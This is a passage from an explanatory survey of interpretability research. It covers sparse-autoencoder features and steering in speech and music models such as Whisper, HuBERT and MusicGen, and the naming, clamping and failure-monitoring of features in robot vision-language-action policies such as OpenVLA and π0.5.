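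Hardly any of HuBERT's features match Whisper's, perhaps because the two models learned different tasks from different data. Even so, both have features that detect laughter. Two features with the same name therefore may not be active at the same moments, and an analyst who has named Whisper's features has to name HuBERT's separately.

A concept can also involve many features. Using recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet, the researchers removed HuBERT features in order of how well each distinguished "A" from the other letters. After each removal, they trained a new classifier on the remaining features. "A" became almost unrecognisable once they had removed 1,152 features, or 19%. The other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% were gone, so the paper's figure of 19 to 27% is the range that erases "A" but not the other vowels.

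The result depends heavily on the classifier. With regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights, removing only 3 to 6% of the features was enough. The researchers prefer the higher figure because the penalty may prevent the classifier from finding information that is still there. But they note that the classifier without the penalty was unstable because it had more features than training examples.

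In a separate test, one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel. A single feature can therefore detect a concept well even though many others carry the same information. Calling it "the A feature" correctly describes when it activates, but switching it off would not remove "A" from the activations. The researchers had to remove about 2,000 features to erase accents, whereas in text models removing a few dozen can be enough to erase a concept such as gender or occupation.

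Some concepts consist of several features in a fixed relationship. In *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia (2026) looked for such concepts in MuQ and MusicFM, two models that turn music into activations for other tasks. They raised the pitch of recordings in steps of one semitone, the distance between neighbouring piano keys, and trained an SAE on each version. The training made every SAE use the same feature numbers for the same moment of a recording.

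Suppose feature 7 in the SAE for the original recordings represents a C major chord. In the SAE for the raised recordings, feature 7 should then represent C sharp major. If its direction is closest to that of feature 19 in the original SAE, then feature 19 also represents C sharp major. Taking this step 12 times covers all the major chords and returns to feature 7. A person who has named one of these features can then name the other 11, and all 12 share the concept "major chord".

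Both models had rings for major and minor chords. MuQ also had an unexpected ring for the subdominant, the chord five semitones above the home chord of a piece. In B flat major, for example, the active feature marks E flat chords. A classifier trained with labels could also detect the home chord from the activations, though less well. No SAE feature corresponded to the home chord. Lin and Xia suggest that such a classifier may assemble it from other information, so a concept that a CAV can detect need not have its own feature.

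### Steering a speech recogniser

Whisper sometimes transcribes speech from recordings that contain none, such as traffic noise. To reduce this, Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these errors from the SAE features and picked the 100 features with the largest weights. They raised or lowered these features while Whisper ran and converted the result back into an activation. They counted a false detection when Whisper's probability of "no speech" was below 50% for a recording without speech.

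| | Unchanged Whisper | Mild steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections, background noise (MUSAN) | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| False detections, sound events (FSD50K) | 26% | 9% | 1% |
| False detections, everyday noise (WHAM) | 51% | 14% | 3% |
| Word errors on clear English speech | 5.1% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

Mild steering lowered false detections by about 70% on average and added 0.4 percentage points to the word error rate. Strong steering almost eliminated false detections but made Whisper useless for transcription. About a quarter of the improvement from mild steering came from the SAE itself. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without any steering, lowered false detections from 51% to 36% on the WHAM recordings. The experiment doesn't test any feature names, because the researchers chose the features by their weights in a classifier.

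A follow-up by Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, used a broader definition of false detections. Steering 25 features in the small version of Whisper lowered their rate from 72.6% to 14.1% but raised word errors on clear English speech from 3.5% to 4.5%. In a large version, steering ten features in each of two layers lowered false detections from 86.9% to 27.3% and raised word errors from 2.1% to 3.7%. Errors on Chinese characters rose much more in the small version, from between 22% and 27% to between 79% and 93%. The researchers think this is partly because the SAEs were not trained on Chinese speech. A dictionary of features may therefore distort sounds that were missing from its training data.

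In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues also compared features with EEG recordings, which measure electrical brain activity at the scalp, from 19 people listening to an audiobook. They tested 1,000 frequently active features from each model against the signal from one electrode. About 1% of Whisper's features and 1.5% of HuBERT's correlated with it to a statistically significant degree, at delays of up to half a second. Many of these features responded to particular vowels. Vowels are usually louder than consonants, so the EEG may simply have followed the loudness of the speech.

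### Features of a music generator

MusicGen generates music from a written prompt, so its features help it predict the next bit of sound rather than choose a class. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) fed about 160,000 music clips, without text, into a small and a large version of the model. They trained four SAEs with different settings on each of five layers per version. They kept only features that were active in 1% to 25% of test clips, because rarer ones have too few examples and more common ones tend to be vague. This left 4,697 features, only 170 of them from the small version. Half of the total came from a single SAE on an early layer of the large version.

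The researchers named the features using Gemini, a general-purpose model that proposed labels from each feature's top ten clips, and a set of music classifiers with fixed lists of genres, moods and instruments. They tested 400 features per method with 80 people. Each listener heard three clips per feature, chose the best of several labels and rated their confidence in it.

| Source of labels | Average confidence (out of 5) | Ratings above 4 |
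|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with fixed lists | 3.96 | 71% |
| Gemini | 3.19 | 47% |

These figures don't show how many features were labelled reliably. Only one person judged each feature for each method, and the study had no control trials with unrelated clips, so it is unclear how confident people would have been about a meaningless label. People were more confident in labels from the fixed lists, but those methods can't produce a name that isn't on the list.

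Some features matched familiar categories, such as Baroque harpsichord or hardstyle techno. Others were coherent but had no established term in music theory. The researchers named four of these by hand: "electronic beeps and boops", "single instrument, single note", "oscillating bell-like timbres" and "romantic poppy MIDI piano", which has mechanical timing and little variation in loudness. They give examples but no count, so it is unknown how common such features are. All four can be described in a few ordinary words. Features that are hard to describe this way would be harder to notice and report.

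When a model generates audio, people can hear what a feature does. Singh and colleagues added a feature's direction to MusicGen's activations while it responded to the prompt "Simple melody". For 268 of the 1,071 features they tested (25%), this made the music more similar to the feature's top clips, as measured by CLAP. In each trial of a listening test with ten people, the listener heard one top clip and chose the best match from three pieces of music. Listeners chose the steered version in 66 of 100 trials, the unsteered version in 17, and a version steered in a random direction in 17. This shows that some features control audible properties of the music, but the test used only the 50 features that responded best to steering.

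*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* found that a few layers control tempo, mood, instruments and genre in three other music generators. An analyst could start by searching for features in those layers.

### Pitch, loudness and timbre

Acoustic measurements can replace captions for some properties. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on audio latents, the compressed codes that many generators produce before a decoder turns them into sound. They used latents from three compression systems, then trained linear classifiers to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the SAE features. For timbre, they used the average frequency of the sound's energy, which roughly measures brightness.

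| Property | Number of levels | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 75–87% | 1.5% |
| Loudness | 20 | 17–63% | 5% |
| Timbre | 20 | 17–46% | 5% |

The features thus carry a lot of information about pitch, but a linear classifier has more difficulty predicting loudness and timbre from them. The scores may understate how close the predictions were, because a prediction that is off by one level counts as wrong. Brightness is only one part of timbre, since a violin and a trumpet can be equally bright but still sound different.

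The classifiers can also track a song as a model generates it. DiffRhythm turns random noise into music, here in 32 steps. On average over 500 prompts, pitch settled first, at around step 21, then timbre, and loudness was still changing at the end.

These names are more dependable than captions because software measures the properties directly. But the researchers chose the three properties in advance, so this method can't reveal a concept that nobody was looking for.

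### What carries over to classifiers

Changing a feature alters the music in MusicGen and the transcript in Whisper. To explain why a classifier labels a clip "applause", an analyst has to show that a feature affects the applause score. Wu and colleagues tried this with neurons in a classifier of 50 sounds. For each class, they switched off all neurons whose description mentioned it, about 2,800 on average. The classifier's score fell by 10.7 points for clips of that class and by 6.8 for clips of other classes. Switching off 3,000 random neurons lowered both by 13.5. The neurons whose descriptions mentioned a class therefore mattered somewhat more for that class than for others, but switching them off also lowered scores for the other classes considerably.

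In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) found class-specific neurons in a general-purpose audio model without using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). These neurons affected how well the model classified sounds, but some responded to several classes with similar acoustic properties.

Faisal and colleagues ran the closest test for SAE features. They asked Qwen2-Audio about a speaker's emotion or sex, selected features by name, and increased their values. This changed 75% of "neutral" answers to "happy", 47% of "happy" answers to "angry", and 61% of "female" answers to "male". Doing the same with the model's original neurons changed between 4% and 13% of answers.

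Raising a feature's activation shows that the feature can produce an answer, but not that the model relied on it for a particular recording. An analyst can test this by setting the feature to zero and checking whether the answer changes. A change shows that the feature mattered, but the model may have used the concept even if the answer stays the same, because other features can carry the same information.

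## Features discovered inside robot policies and named afterwards

To learn what a feature does inside a robot policy, someone has to let the robot act and watch what happens, whereas a person can hear a feature's effect on MusicGen's output within seconds. Several groups have searched VLAs for features since 2025, but they disagree about how many are general concepts.

### The parts of a VLA

Developers build a VLA from a vision-language model already trained on large collections of images and text. This backbone splits each camera image into patches and the instruction into words or parts of words. Researchers call all of these pieces tokens, and every layer computes a separate activation for each token.

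VLAs differ in how they produce movements. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, generates an action token by token, as a language model generates text. π0.5 generates actions with a second network, the action expert. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version whose action expert has 300 million parameters and whose backbone includes a language model with 2 billion. The expert starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into the next 50 actions, using the backbone's intermediate results. In the paper's tests, the robot carried out the first five of these actions before the model ran again.

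An analyst can look for features in either the backbone, which processes the scene and the instruction, or the action expert, which directly produces the movement.

### Why movements are harder to name than words

An analyst can name a feature in a language model by checking which words it makes more likely, or by reading the passages that activate it. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, point out that neither method works well for vision-language-action policies (VLAs). A VLA outputs control values, which have no dictionary meaning, and the examples that activate a feature are moments in a video.

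Testing a name is also slow. If changing a feature moves the gripper one centimetre to the left, the movement could be noise or the start of a different grasp, and only the rest of the rollout shows which. Jin and colleagues used 50 rollouts to test one feature at one strength on a set of ten tasks. At that rate, testing all the features in a dictionary of 2,048 would take more than 100,000 rollouts.

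### Neurons read as words

The backbone did learn from text, and Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this to name single neurons. In each layer, a part called the feed-forward network computes

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where aᵢ is the activity of neuron i for the current input and vᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the output. Because vᵢ has the same format as the backbone's final output, software can convert it into a ranking of words. For one neuron the top entries were all forms of "up", and for another they included "tough", "strength" and "toughness".

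The researchers examined ten neurons per layer in π0, a predecessor of π0.5, and in the vision-language model that π0 was built from. They counted a neuron as having a pattern if at least 4 of its top 30 words had something in common. Neurons with patterns were about equally common in both models, so training on robot movements had not erased the vocabulary. However, the test is lenient, and some patterns were only similarities in spelling.

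The researchers steered the policy by setting the activity of a few chosen neurons to a fixed value. In simulated tasks with OpenVLA, groups of "fast" neurons made the arm move 28% further on average than groups of "slow" ones. "Up" neurons from the second half of the network had almost as much effect as "up" neurons from all layers, while those from the first half had very little effect.

They also tested a version of π0 on a real arm. They first trained it on demonstrations of the arm carrying a toy penguin at different heights or a toy seal at different speeds, with instructions that didn't mention height or speed. Steering six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering six "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Steering the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the policy already moved high and fast. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction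 had less effect than steering.

The speed result is weaker than the height result. The robot never performed a complete slow run, because it carried out only the unsteered actions while the software recorded what the steered model would have done at each moment. The "slow" group also combined three neurons for words like "slow" with three for words like "safe", so the experiment can't show whether "slow" or "safe" describes the effect.

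Jin and colleagues tried the method on a real robot running π0.5. The table held a red and a yellow group of chips, and the instruction was "Approach the chips". They steered either six neurons for "red" or six for "yellow". The arm didn't consistently move towards the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random neurons. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. Researchers therefore need to test whether a neuron's top words predict its effect on the robot, and the outcome may depend on the policy and the concept.

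### Linear observers

An analyst who already has labels can skip the search for names. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), train a linear observer to read a chosen property, such as the state of the robot, from an activation x:

f(x) = Wᵀx + b

Training adjusts W and b to match the labels. A second component, the controller, adds a small correction to the activation to bring the property into a desired range. Both are fast enough to use while the robot moves.

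Observers recovered action-related properties accurately from π0.5 but poorly from OpenVLA, and the corrections reliably steered π0.5. Yet Swann and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear classifiers recovered object positions and actions from most layers of OpenVLA with over 90% accuracy. How hard OpenVLA is to read may therefore depend on the property and on how researchers measure success. Observers find only properties that researchers have labelled.

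### General and memorised features

Swann and colleagues used SAEs to look for features without using labels. They averaged the activations of all tokens at each moment and trained an SAE on the averages. For the backbone of π0.5, each dictionary had 2,048 features, about 100 of them active at a time.

The recordings came from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks with few different scenes, and DROID, a set of recordings from real robots in many places. The researchers looked at when each of 120 randomly chosen features became active, and judged 95 of them interpretable. A feature counted as interpretable even if it responded to only one scene.

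They called a feature general if it marks the same kind of event in many different episodes, and memorised if it belongs to one episode, scene or narrow version of a task. To sort thousands of features, they labelled 30 by hand and fitted a formula to the labels. For LIBERO, the probability that a feature is general is

P = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52m − 0.36r)

Here o is how many times the feature switches on in an episode, c is the share of episodes in which it appears, m is its typical peak activation, and r is the share of the episode it stays on each time. As before, σ turns the sum into a probability.

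| Policy and data | Features | Classed as general | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |

The researchers conclude that most features are memorised and that more varied training data leads to more general ones. They acknowledge that the formula misses some general features. Feature 1939, for example, appears at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, whatever the scene or task, and seems to represent the arm's starting position. The formula classifies it as memorised because its values (o = 1, c = 0.732, m = 0.037 and r = 0.127) give P = 0.27. If it switched on twice per episode, P would be 0.70.

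The formula for DROID uses different weights. It would give feature 1939 a score of P = 0.64, and the feature would then count as general. Part of the difference between LIBERO and DROID may therefore come from the formulas.

Some of the general features are easy to recognise. Feature 128 is active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp, and feature 1902 is active while the arm carries an object to its destination. The researchers steered each feature on three simulated tasks. Turning up feature 128 made the arm approach the object and hover above it without grasping. When they turned up feature 1902, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, and in one task it pushed the basket out of the way. Both results fit the features' names, but steering many other features with a clear pattern had little or unpredictable effect.

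### Features tied to turning points of the arm's path

Swann and colleagues had to watch videos to interpret a feature. Jin and colleagues instead start from events in the movement, which software can find without examining the network. The software picks the fewest points on the gripper's path needed for straight lines between them to stay close to the path. These turning points often mark moments such as a grasp or a release. The software then groups similar turning points from rollouts of the same task, using the camera images, the robot's state and the time.

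Features score high if they change at these events. The software compares each feature's activity around an event with three shapes: a brief peak, a step up and a step down. Suppose the comparison covers five moments, with the event at the third. A feature with activations of 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 matches the step up and scores 3.3. A feature that stays at 9 throughout scores 0 because it doesn't change at the event.

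Before testing features, the researchers checked whether the policies still worked when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation. π0.5 did, with success rates of at least 95% at every layer they tried. OpenVLA's rollout success rate fell from 68% to 0.2% or less with reconstructions at layers 0, 16 or 24, although those at layers 16 and 24 captured at least 99.8% of the variation in the activations. With reconstructions at layer 31, the last layer, it fell to 34.8%.

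The researchers attribute this to the way OpenVLA encodes actions. Each action consists of seven tokens with 256 possible values each, so even a nearly perfect reconstruction can lose information the policy needs to choose the right value, and such errors add up in a closed loop. In failed rollouts, the arm usually nearly stopped. The camera image then stayed the same, so nothing prompted the policy to start moving again.

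To test single features without this problem, the researchers computed the reconstruction with and without the feature and added only the difference to the original activation. The table shows success rates after they switched off one feature at a time, with ranges over the layers they tested:

| Part of the policy | Unchanged | Features that change at events | Most active features | Random features |
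|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 49% | 64% | 69% |
| π0.5, backbone | 97% | 94–96% | 94–97% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96% | 0–15% | 0–0.2% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, the features tied to events clearly mattered more than the others. In the action expert, switching off almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, so a failure there is weak evidence of what the feature represents. In the backbone, no single feature mattered much.

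The features were not specific to one task. Switching off a feature chosen for its response to an event in one task lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 17.8 percentage points on that task and by 17.3 on a different one. Many of these features probably contribute to steps that the tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

Success rates also don't capture changes in how the robot moves. Amplifying one feature in the action expert by half made the arm lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher on average, and all 20 rollouts still succeeded. But a feature picked at random also raised the lift, by 6.1 centimetres. In a later test with new starting positions and another SAE, a highly ranked feature raised it by only 0.9 centimetres. The researchers used a vision-language model to describe the events but not the features, and they say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

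### Names that have to hold on new runs

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, name features with a fixed rule instead of a human observer. Their method, MIND, trains an SAE on each token's activation separately. The dictionary has four times as many features as the activation has dimensions, or 16,384 for OpenVLA.

The researchers write the list of possible names before looking at any feature. State concepts describe the current situation, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the next action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator supplies the correct labels. For each feature and concept, the software computes

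precision = (moments when the feature is active and the concept is true) ÷ (moments when the feature is active)

recall = (moments when the feature is active and the concept is true) ÷ (moments when the concept is true)

A name qualifies if it has a precision of at least 0.9, a recall of at least 0.05 and at least 50 active moments. To ignore weak activity, the software may count a feature as active only above 10%, 20% or 30% of its maximum. If several names qualify, the software picks the one with the highest recall.

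Suppose a feature is active at 200 moments, and the gripper closes next at 150 of them. The name "gripper closing next" then has a precision of 0.75, which is too low. If only activations above 20% of the feature's maximum are counted, 100 moments remain, and the gripper closes next at 94 of them, so the precision rises to 0.94. If the gripper closes next at 400 moments in total, the recall is 94 ÷ 400 = 0.24, and the name qualifies. "Gripper near the bowl" might be true at 92 of the same 100 moments but at 1,000 in total, which gives a recall of 0.09. The feature is therefore named "gripper closing next".

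The software then tests this name on runs that were not used to choose it. Suppose the feature is active at 60 moments in these runs, and the gripper closes next at 55 of them. If there are 250 closing moments in total, the name has a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.22, and it passes. With only 53 correct moments, the precision would be 0.88, and the name would fail. The active moments must also come from at least five runs, with no more than half from any one run.

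In OpenVLA, 15 to 31 features per dictionary that were named after decisions kept their names in tasks with new starting positions, as did 13 to 28 named after states. Single neurons, random directions and an untrained copy of the policy produced no valid names. In π0.5, the dictionaries covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for single activation values and 8 to 11 for random directions. Two sparse autoencoders trained on OpenVLA from different random initializations shared over 80% of their named features.

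These controls are necessary because high precision can be easy to reach. If the hand is open most of the time, many directions will be active mainly when it is open. On a real robot running π0.5, thousands of random directions passed the test for concepts that apply to every action token, such as an open hand. The researchers counted these concepts separately.

The low recall requirement also limits what a name means. A feature called "gripper closing next" reliably indicates that the gripper is about to close, but it may not activate up to 95% of the times the gripper closes.

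### Clamping a named feature

The naming test shows when a feature is active, not whether it affects the movement. For decision concepts, Ahmed and colleagues therefore clamped the feature, which means holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value throughout a simulated rollout. They then measured the share of steps on which the arm moved in the named direction. The table shows 6 of the 14 tests on OpenVLA:

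| Task set and concept | Unchanged | Feature clamped | Other features clamped | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, move forward or back (−x) | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Spatial, move down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Object, move up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Object, move down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Goal, move down | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Goal, turn | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

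In 12 of the 14 tests, the share rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Both exceptions involved moving down. The 14 concepts cover only seven kinds of movement, because the researchers tested some kinds in several task sets. Where no feature's name held up for a concept, they clamped the best available feature. The contrast with other features and random directions is still large, and the tests used a task that was not used to train the SAE or choose the names.

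On π0.5, clamping the feature named for movement in the +x direction lowered the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, the opposite of what the name suggested. Clamping features that the software associated with −x, but with a precision too low for a name, raised the share of +x steps to 1.00.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name is still correct, because linear classifiers trained with labels show the same reversal. Every direction that predicted a movement pointed slightly against the direction that caused it. This is also why TCAV needs the derivative as well as the CAV. An engineer who turned up the "+x" feature to move the arm that way would send it in the opposite direction.

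The researchers clamped features only in simulation. They did not clamp state features such as "bowl grasped", so the only evidence for those is that they are active at the right moments.

### From an alarm to a diagnosis

MIND uses the named features to look for the cause of a failure inside the policy. For example, when a gripper closes beside a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. MIND only reads the activations while the robot works, so errors in the SAE's reconstruction don't affect the movement.

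At every moment, the software records whether each named feature is active, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off. A weighted sum of these numbers gives a failure score, and an alarm sounds if the score stays above a threshold for three frames. Because the score is a sum, the software can calculate how much each concept raised it above the average for successful runs:

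contribution = weight × (current value − average value in successful runs)

Suppose "bowl grasped" has a weight of −5 and is active in 40% of recent frames in an average successful run, but in none in the current run. It contributes −5 × (0 − 0.4) = 2.0. If "gripper closing next" has a weight of 3 and is active in 50% of recent frames instead of the usual 10%, it contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the missing grasp is the main reason for the alarm.

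The researchers compared this monitor with one that reads the full activations. The table shows the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Policy and tasks | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
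| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The monitor loses almost no accuracy when it is restricted to named features. On the simulated π0.5 tasks, it caught 99% of failures and raised half as many false alarms as the monitor that used the full activations, which caught 95%. On the real robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so few frames showed the failure.

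After an alarm, a language model writes a short diagnosis from the record. In one OpenVLA run, the alarm sounded 32 steps after the bowl task had started to go wrong. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl had activated. From this, the language model wrote that the policy had "decided to close the gripper five times" without a lasting grasp.

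In the notes, between 85% and 89% of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and motion matched the record. But when checked against what had happened in the simulator, the notes gave the correct type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and a third of π0.5 cases. A simple rule applied to the same record was correct in 16 of the 48 OpenVLA cases.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the list of concepts lacks the stages needed to tell failures apart, and that the language model is not the main problem. The low recall requirement may also contribute. If the feature for "gripper near the bowl" is often inactive when the gripper is near the bowl, its inactivity is weak evidence that the policy misjudged the distance. False activations caused errors too. On the real robot, features for holding a lid came on briefly in attempts that never grasped it, so the notes confused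 failures to grasp the lid with failures to place it.

### The dispute over memorised features

Ahmed and colleagues reject Swann and colleagues' conclusion that most features are memorised. They attribute that conclusion to the method, mainly to its averaging over tokens and its use of feature names that nobody tested on new episodes.

Averaging across tokens could hide features. π0.5 processes 768 image patches at each moment, along with the words of the instruction. A feature with a strength of 8 at a single token adds only about 0.01 to the average, while a property of the whole scene is present at many tokens and remains detectable. Averaging would therefore favour features that identify a particular scene. Swann and colleagues chose to average because each moment corresponds to one action, and because storing every token of their DROID recordings would have taken about 3.5 terabytes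 per layer.

They also tried averaging the patches of each camera image while keeping the words separate. The resulting features were harder to interpret, and fewer than ten per layer seemed general. This is weak evidence against the explanation based on averaging, but it doesn't rule it out, because the patches were still averaged. Ahmed and colleagues did not run their own method with averaged tokens, so the effect of averaging alone is unknown.

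The second objection is partly right. Swann and colleagues did check their hand-labelled features in further episodes, but by eye and without a fixed pass mark. They classified the rest with a formula based on only 30 examples.

The two sets of numbers also contradict each other less than they seem to. At most 59 of the 16,384 features (0.4%) in an OpenVLA dictionary kept a decision or state name on new starting positions, and Swann and colleagues classed the same share of OpenVLA's features as general. The figures measure different things, since a general feature may have no name on MIND's list, and many features may describe image patches. But neither is evidence that general features make up a large part of OpenVLA's dictionary.

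The studies also use "general" in different senses. For π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues tested feature names on new arrangements of objects in the same task, so a feature could pass and still be useless in another kitchen. For OpenVLA, they added one unfamiliar task per set, but all ten tasks in two of LIBERO's task sets share a single basic scene. Swann and colleagues set a stricter requirement by looking for features that appear across many tasks and scenes, although their formula also penalises features for switching on only once.

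Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) got different shares in *Beyond Task Success*, for which they adapted Swann and colleagues' measures, added others and trained a new classifier. They classed as memorised 64% of the features that process π0.5's current view and 44% of those that process its actions. For X-VLA, another VLA, the figures were 99% and 37%. They used late layers and describe their labels as weak, so these percentages are no more definitive than the earlier ones. The share of memorised features evidently depends on the policy, the layer and the classifier.

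All three groups found some features that recur across episodes, and Jin and colleagues' results suggest that some of these features contribute to several tasks. We don't yet know how many there are or whether their names would hold outside the benchmark. Researchers have also approached the second question by swapping activations between tasks. To resolve the dispute over averaging, researchers would have to train SAEs with and without averaging on the same rollouts and test both sets of names in unfamiliar scenes.

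## Whether a robot policy uses a concept or replays a movement

Suppose a feature becomes active whenever a robot grasps a cup, and the cup stood in the same spot in every training run. The feature may represent grasping a cup or the gripper's arrival at that spot. Both descriptions apply at the same moments, so they have the same precision and recall as names for the feature. Clamping the feature, as Ahmed and colleagues did with theirs, doesn't show which description is right, because an arm that moves to the cup also moves to the spot.

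LIBERO makes it likely that object and location will be confused. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that each LIBERO task comes with 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout. To separate the two, researchers can move the object and watch where the arm goes. They can also record activations in one scene and insert them into another.

### Moved, missing and swapped objects

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) altered LIBERO's scenes and instructions. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stands. The arm also followed nearly the same path when the instruction was "xxx".

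OpenVLA and π0 succeed in over 90% of standard LIBERO runs, but in none when objects start in new positions. With the same change, π0.5 reached at most 38% on any of the four task sets. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, adding distracting objects and displacing the target separately. Adding distracting objects hardly affected five of the models, while displacing the target lowered success considerably.

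A policy can learn an object's name as a label for a position. In one LIBERO task set, several target objects occupy the same position in their respective tasks. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) reports that VLAs still picked up the task's target object when the instruction named a different one, provided the named object had occupied the same position in training.

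Singh and Kanjilal measured how success depends on distance. They moved only the object to be picked up and compared π0.5, fine-tuned on the original demonstrations, with their own policy, RageVLA, which had trained on randomly rearranged scenes. The ranges cover two directions of movement, with 200 runs for each:

| Displacement | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91–92% | 98–99.5% |
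| 14 cm | 60–61% | 88–94% |
| 21 cm | 19–40% | 84–91% |
| 28 cm | 7–11% | 50–87% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 26–45% |

At 35 centimetres, half of the runs were impossible for any policy, mostly because the object was out of reach or the basket was off the table. The results for π0.5 don't fit simple replay of a movement. A gripper that always went to the same point would miss an object 7 centimetres away, yet π0.5 succeeded in more than nine out of ten runs. It must use the camera images to adjust its path, but only within a limited range.

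### Policies as lookup tables

The case for replay is stronger for small policies trained on a single task. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, studied diffusion policies, which turn random numbers step by step into a sequence of actions. They trained one to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time. To measure how closely a new path copies an old one, they computed

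S = 1 − d₁ ÷ d₁₂

Here d₁ is the average distance between the new path and the most similar training path, and d₁₂ is the distance between that training path and the second most similar one. If d₁ is 1 centimetre and d₁₂ is 5, the score is 0.8. An exact copy scores 1, and a path halfway between two training paths scores 0.5.

When the cup was between trained positions, the policy closely followed one of the four nearest training paths instead of blending them. It also followed a training path when the researchers replaced the fixed camera's image with a photograph of a cat or a dog.

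He and colleagues then built an actual lookup table. It finds the moment in the stored demonstrations most similar to the current camera images and gripper position, and repeats the actions that followed. With the cup in positions used in training, a version that used only the images succeeded every time, as did the diffusion policy. The images-only version took about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 2.65 for the diffusion policy.

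They acknowledge that their results cover only small datasets. In a toy example, they trained a large network to generate points on the outline of a star. With 20 training points, it reproduced those points, but with 100,000 it learned the whole outline. A policy trained on 30 demonstrations is close to the 20-point case, so their results provide little evidence about a VLA trained on many tasks and places.

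### Inserting one task's activations into another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, looked for replay inside VLAs. Their test has four steps:

1. The policy completes task A while software records its activations at every step.
2. The policy starts task B, in a different scene and with the instruction for B.
3. At every step, the software overwrites the activations at certain layers with those from the same step of task A. The rest of the network then computes the action.
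4. The researchers compare the resulting movement with normal runs of A and B.

In the main test on π0.5, they replaced the activations at the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. To classify the result, they computed

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

where a is the action during the insertion, a_A and a_B are the actions in normal runs, and cos is the cosine similarity. A positive Δ means that the movement is more like task A. Values between −0.05 and 0.05 count as ties, and the override rate leaves them out:

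override rate = (cases with Δ > 0.05) ÷ (cases with Δ > 0.05 or Δ < −0.05)

Suppose 60 of 100 cases clearly resemble A, 10 clearly resemble B, and 30 are ties, of which 12 lean slightly towards A. Without the ties, the override rate is 60 ÷ 70 = 86%. Including them lowers it to (60 + 12) ÷ 100 = 72%.

| Model | Episodes | Override rate | With ties counted | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
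| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8%* | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7%* | 0% |

\* Based on the gripper's velocity instead of the policy's actions, and on fewer episodes (2,907 for X-VLA and 180 for GR00T N1.5).

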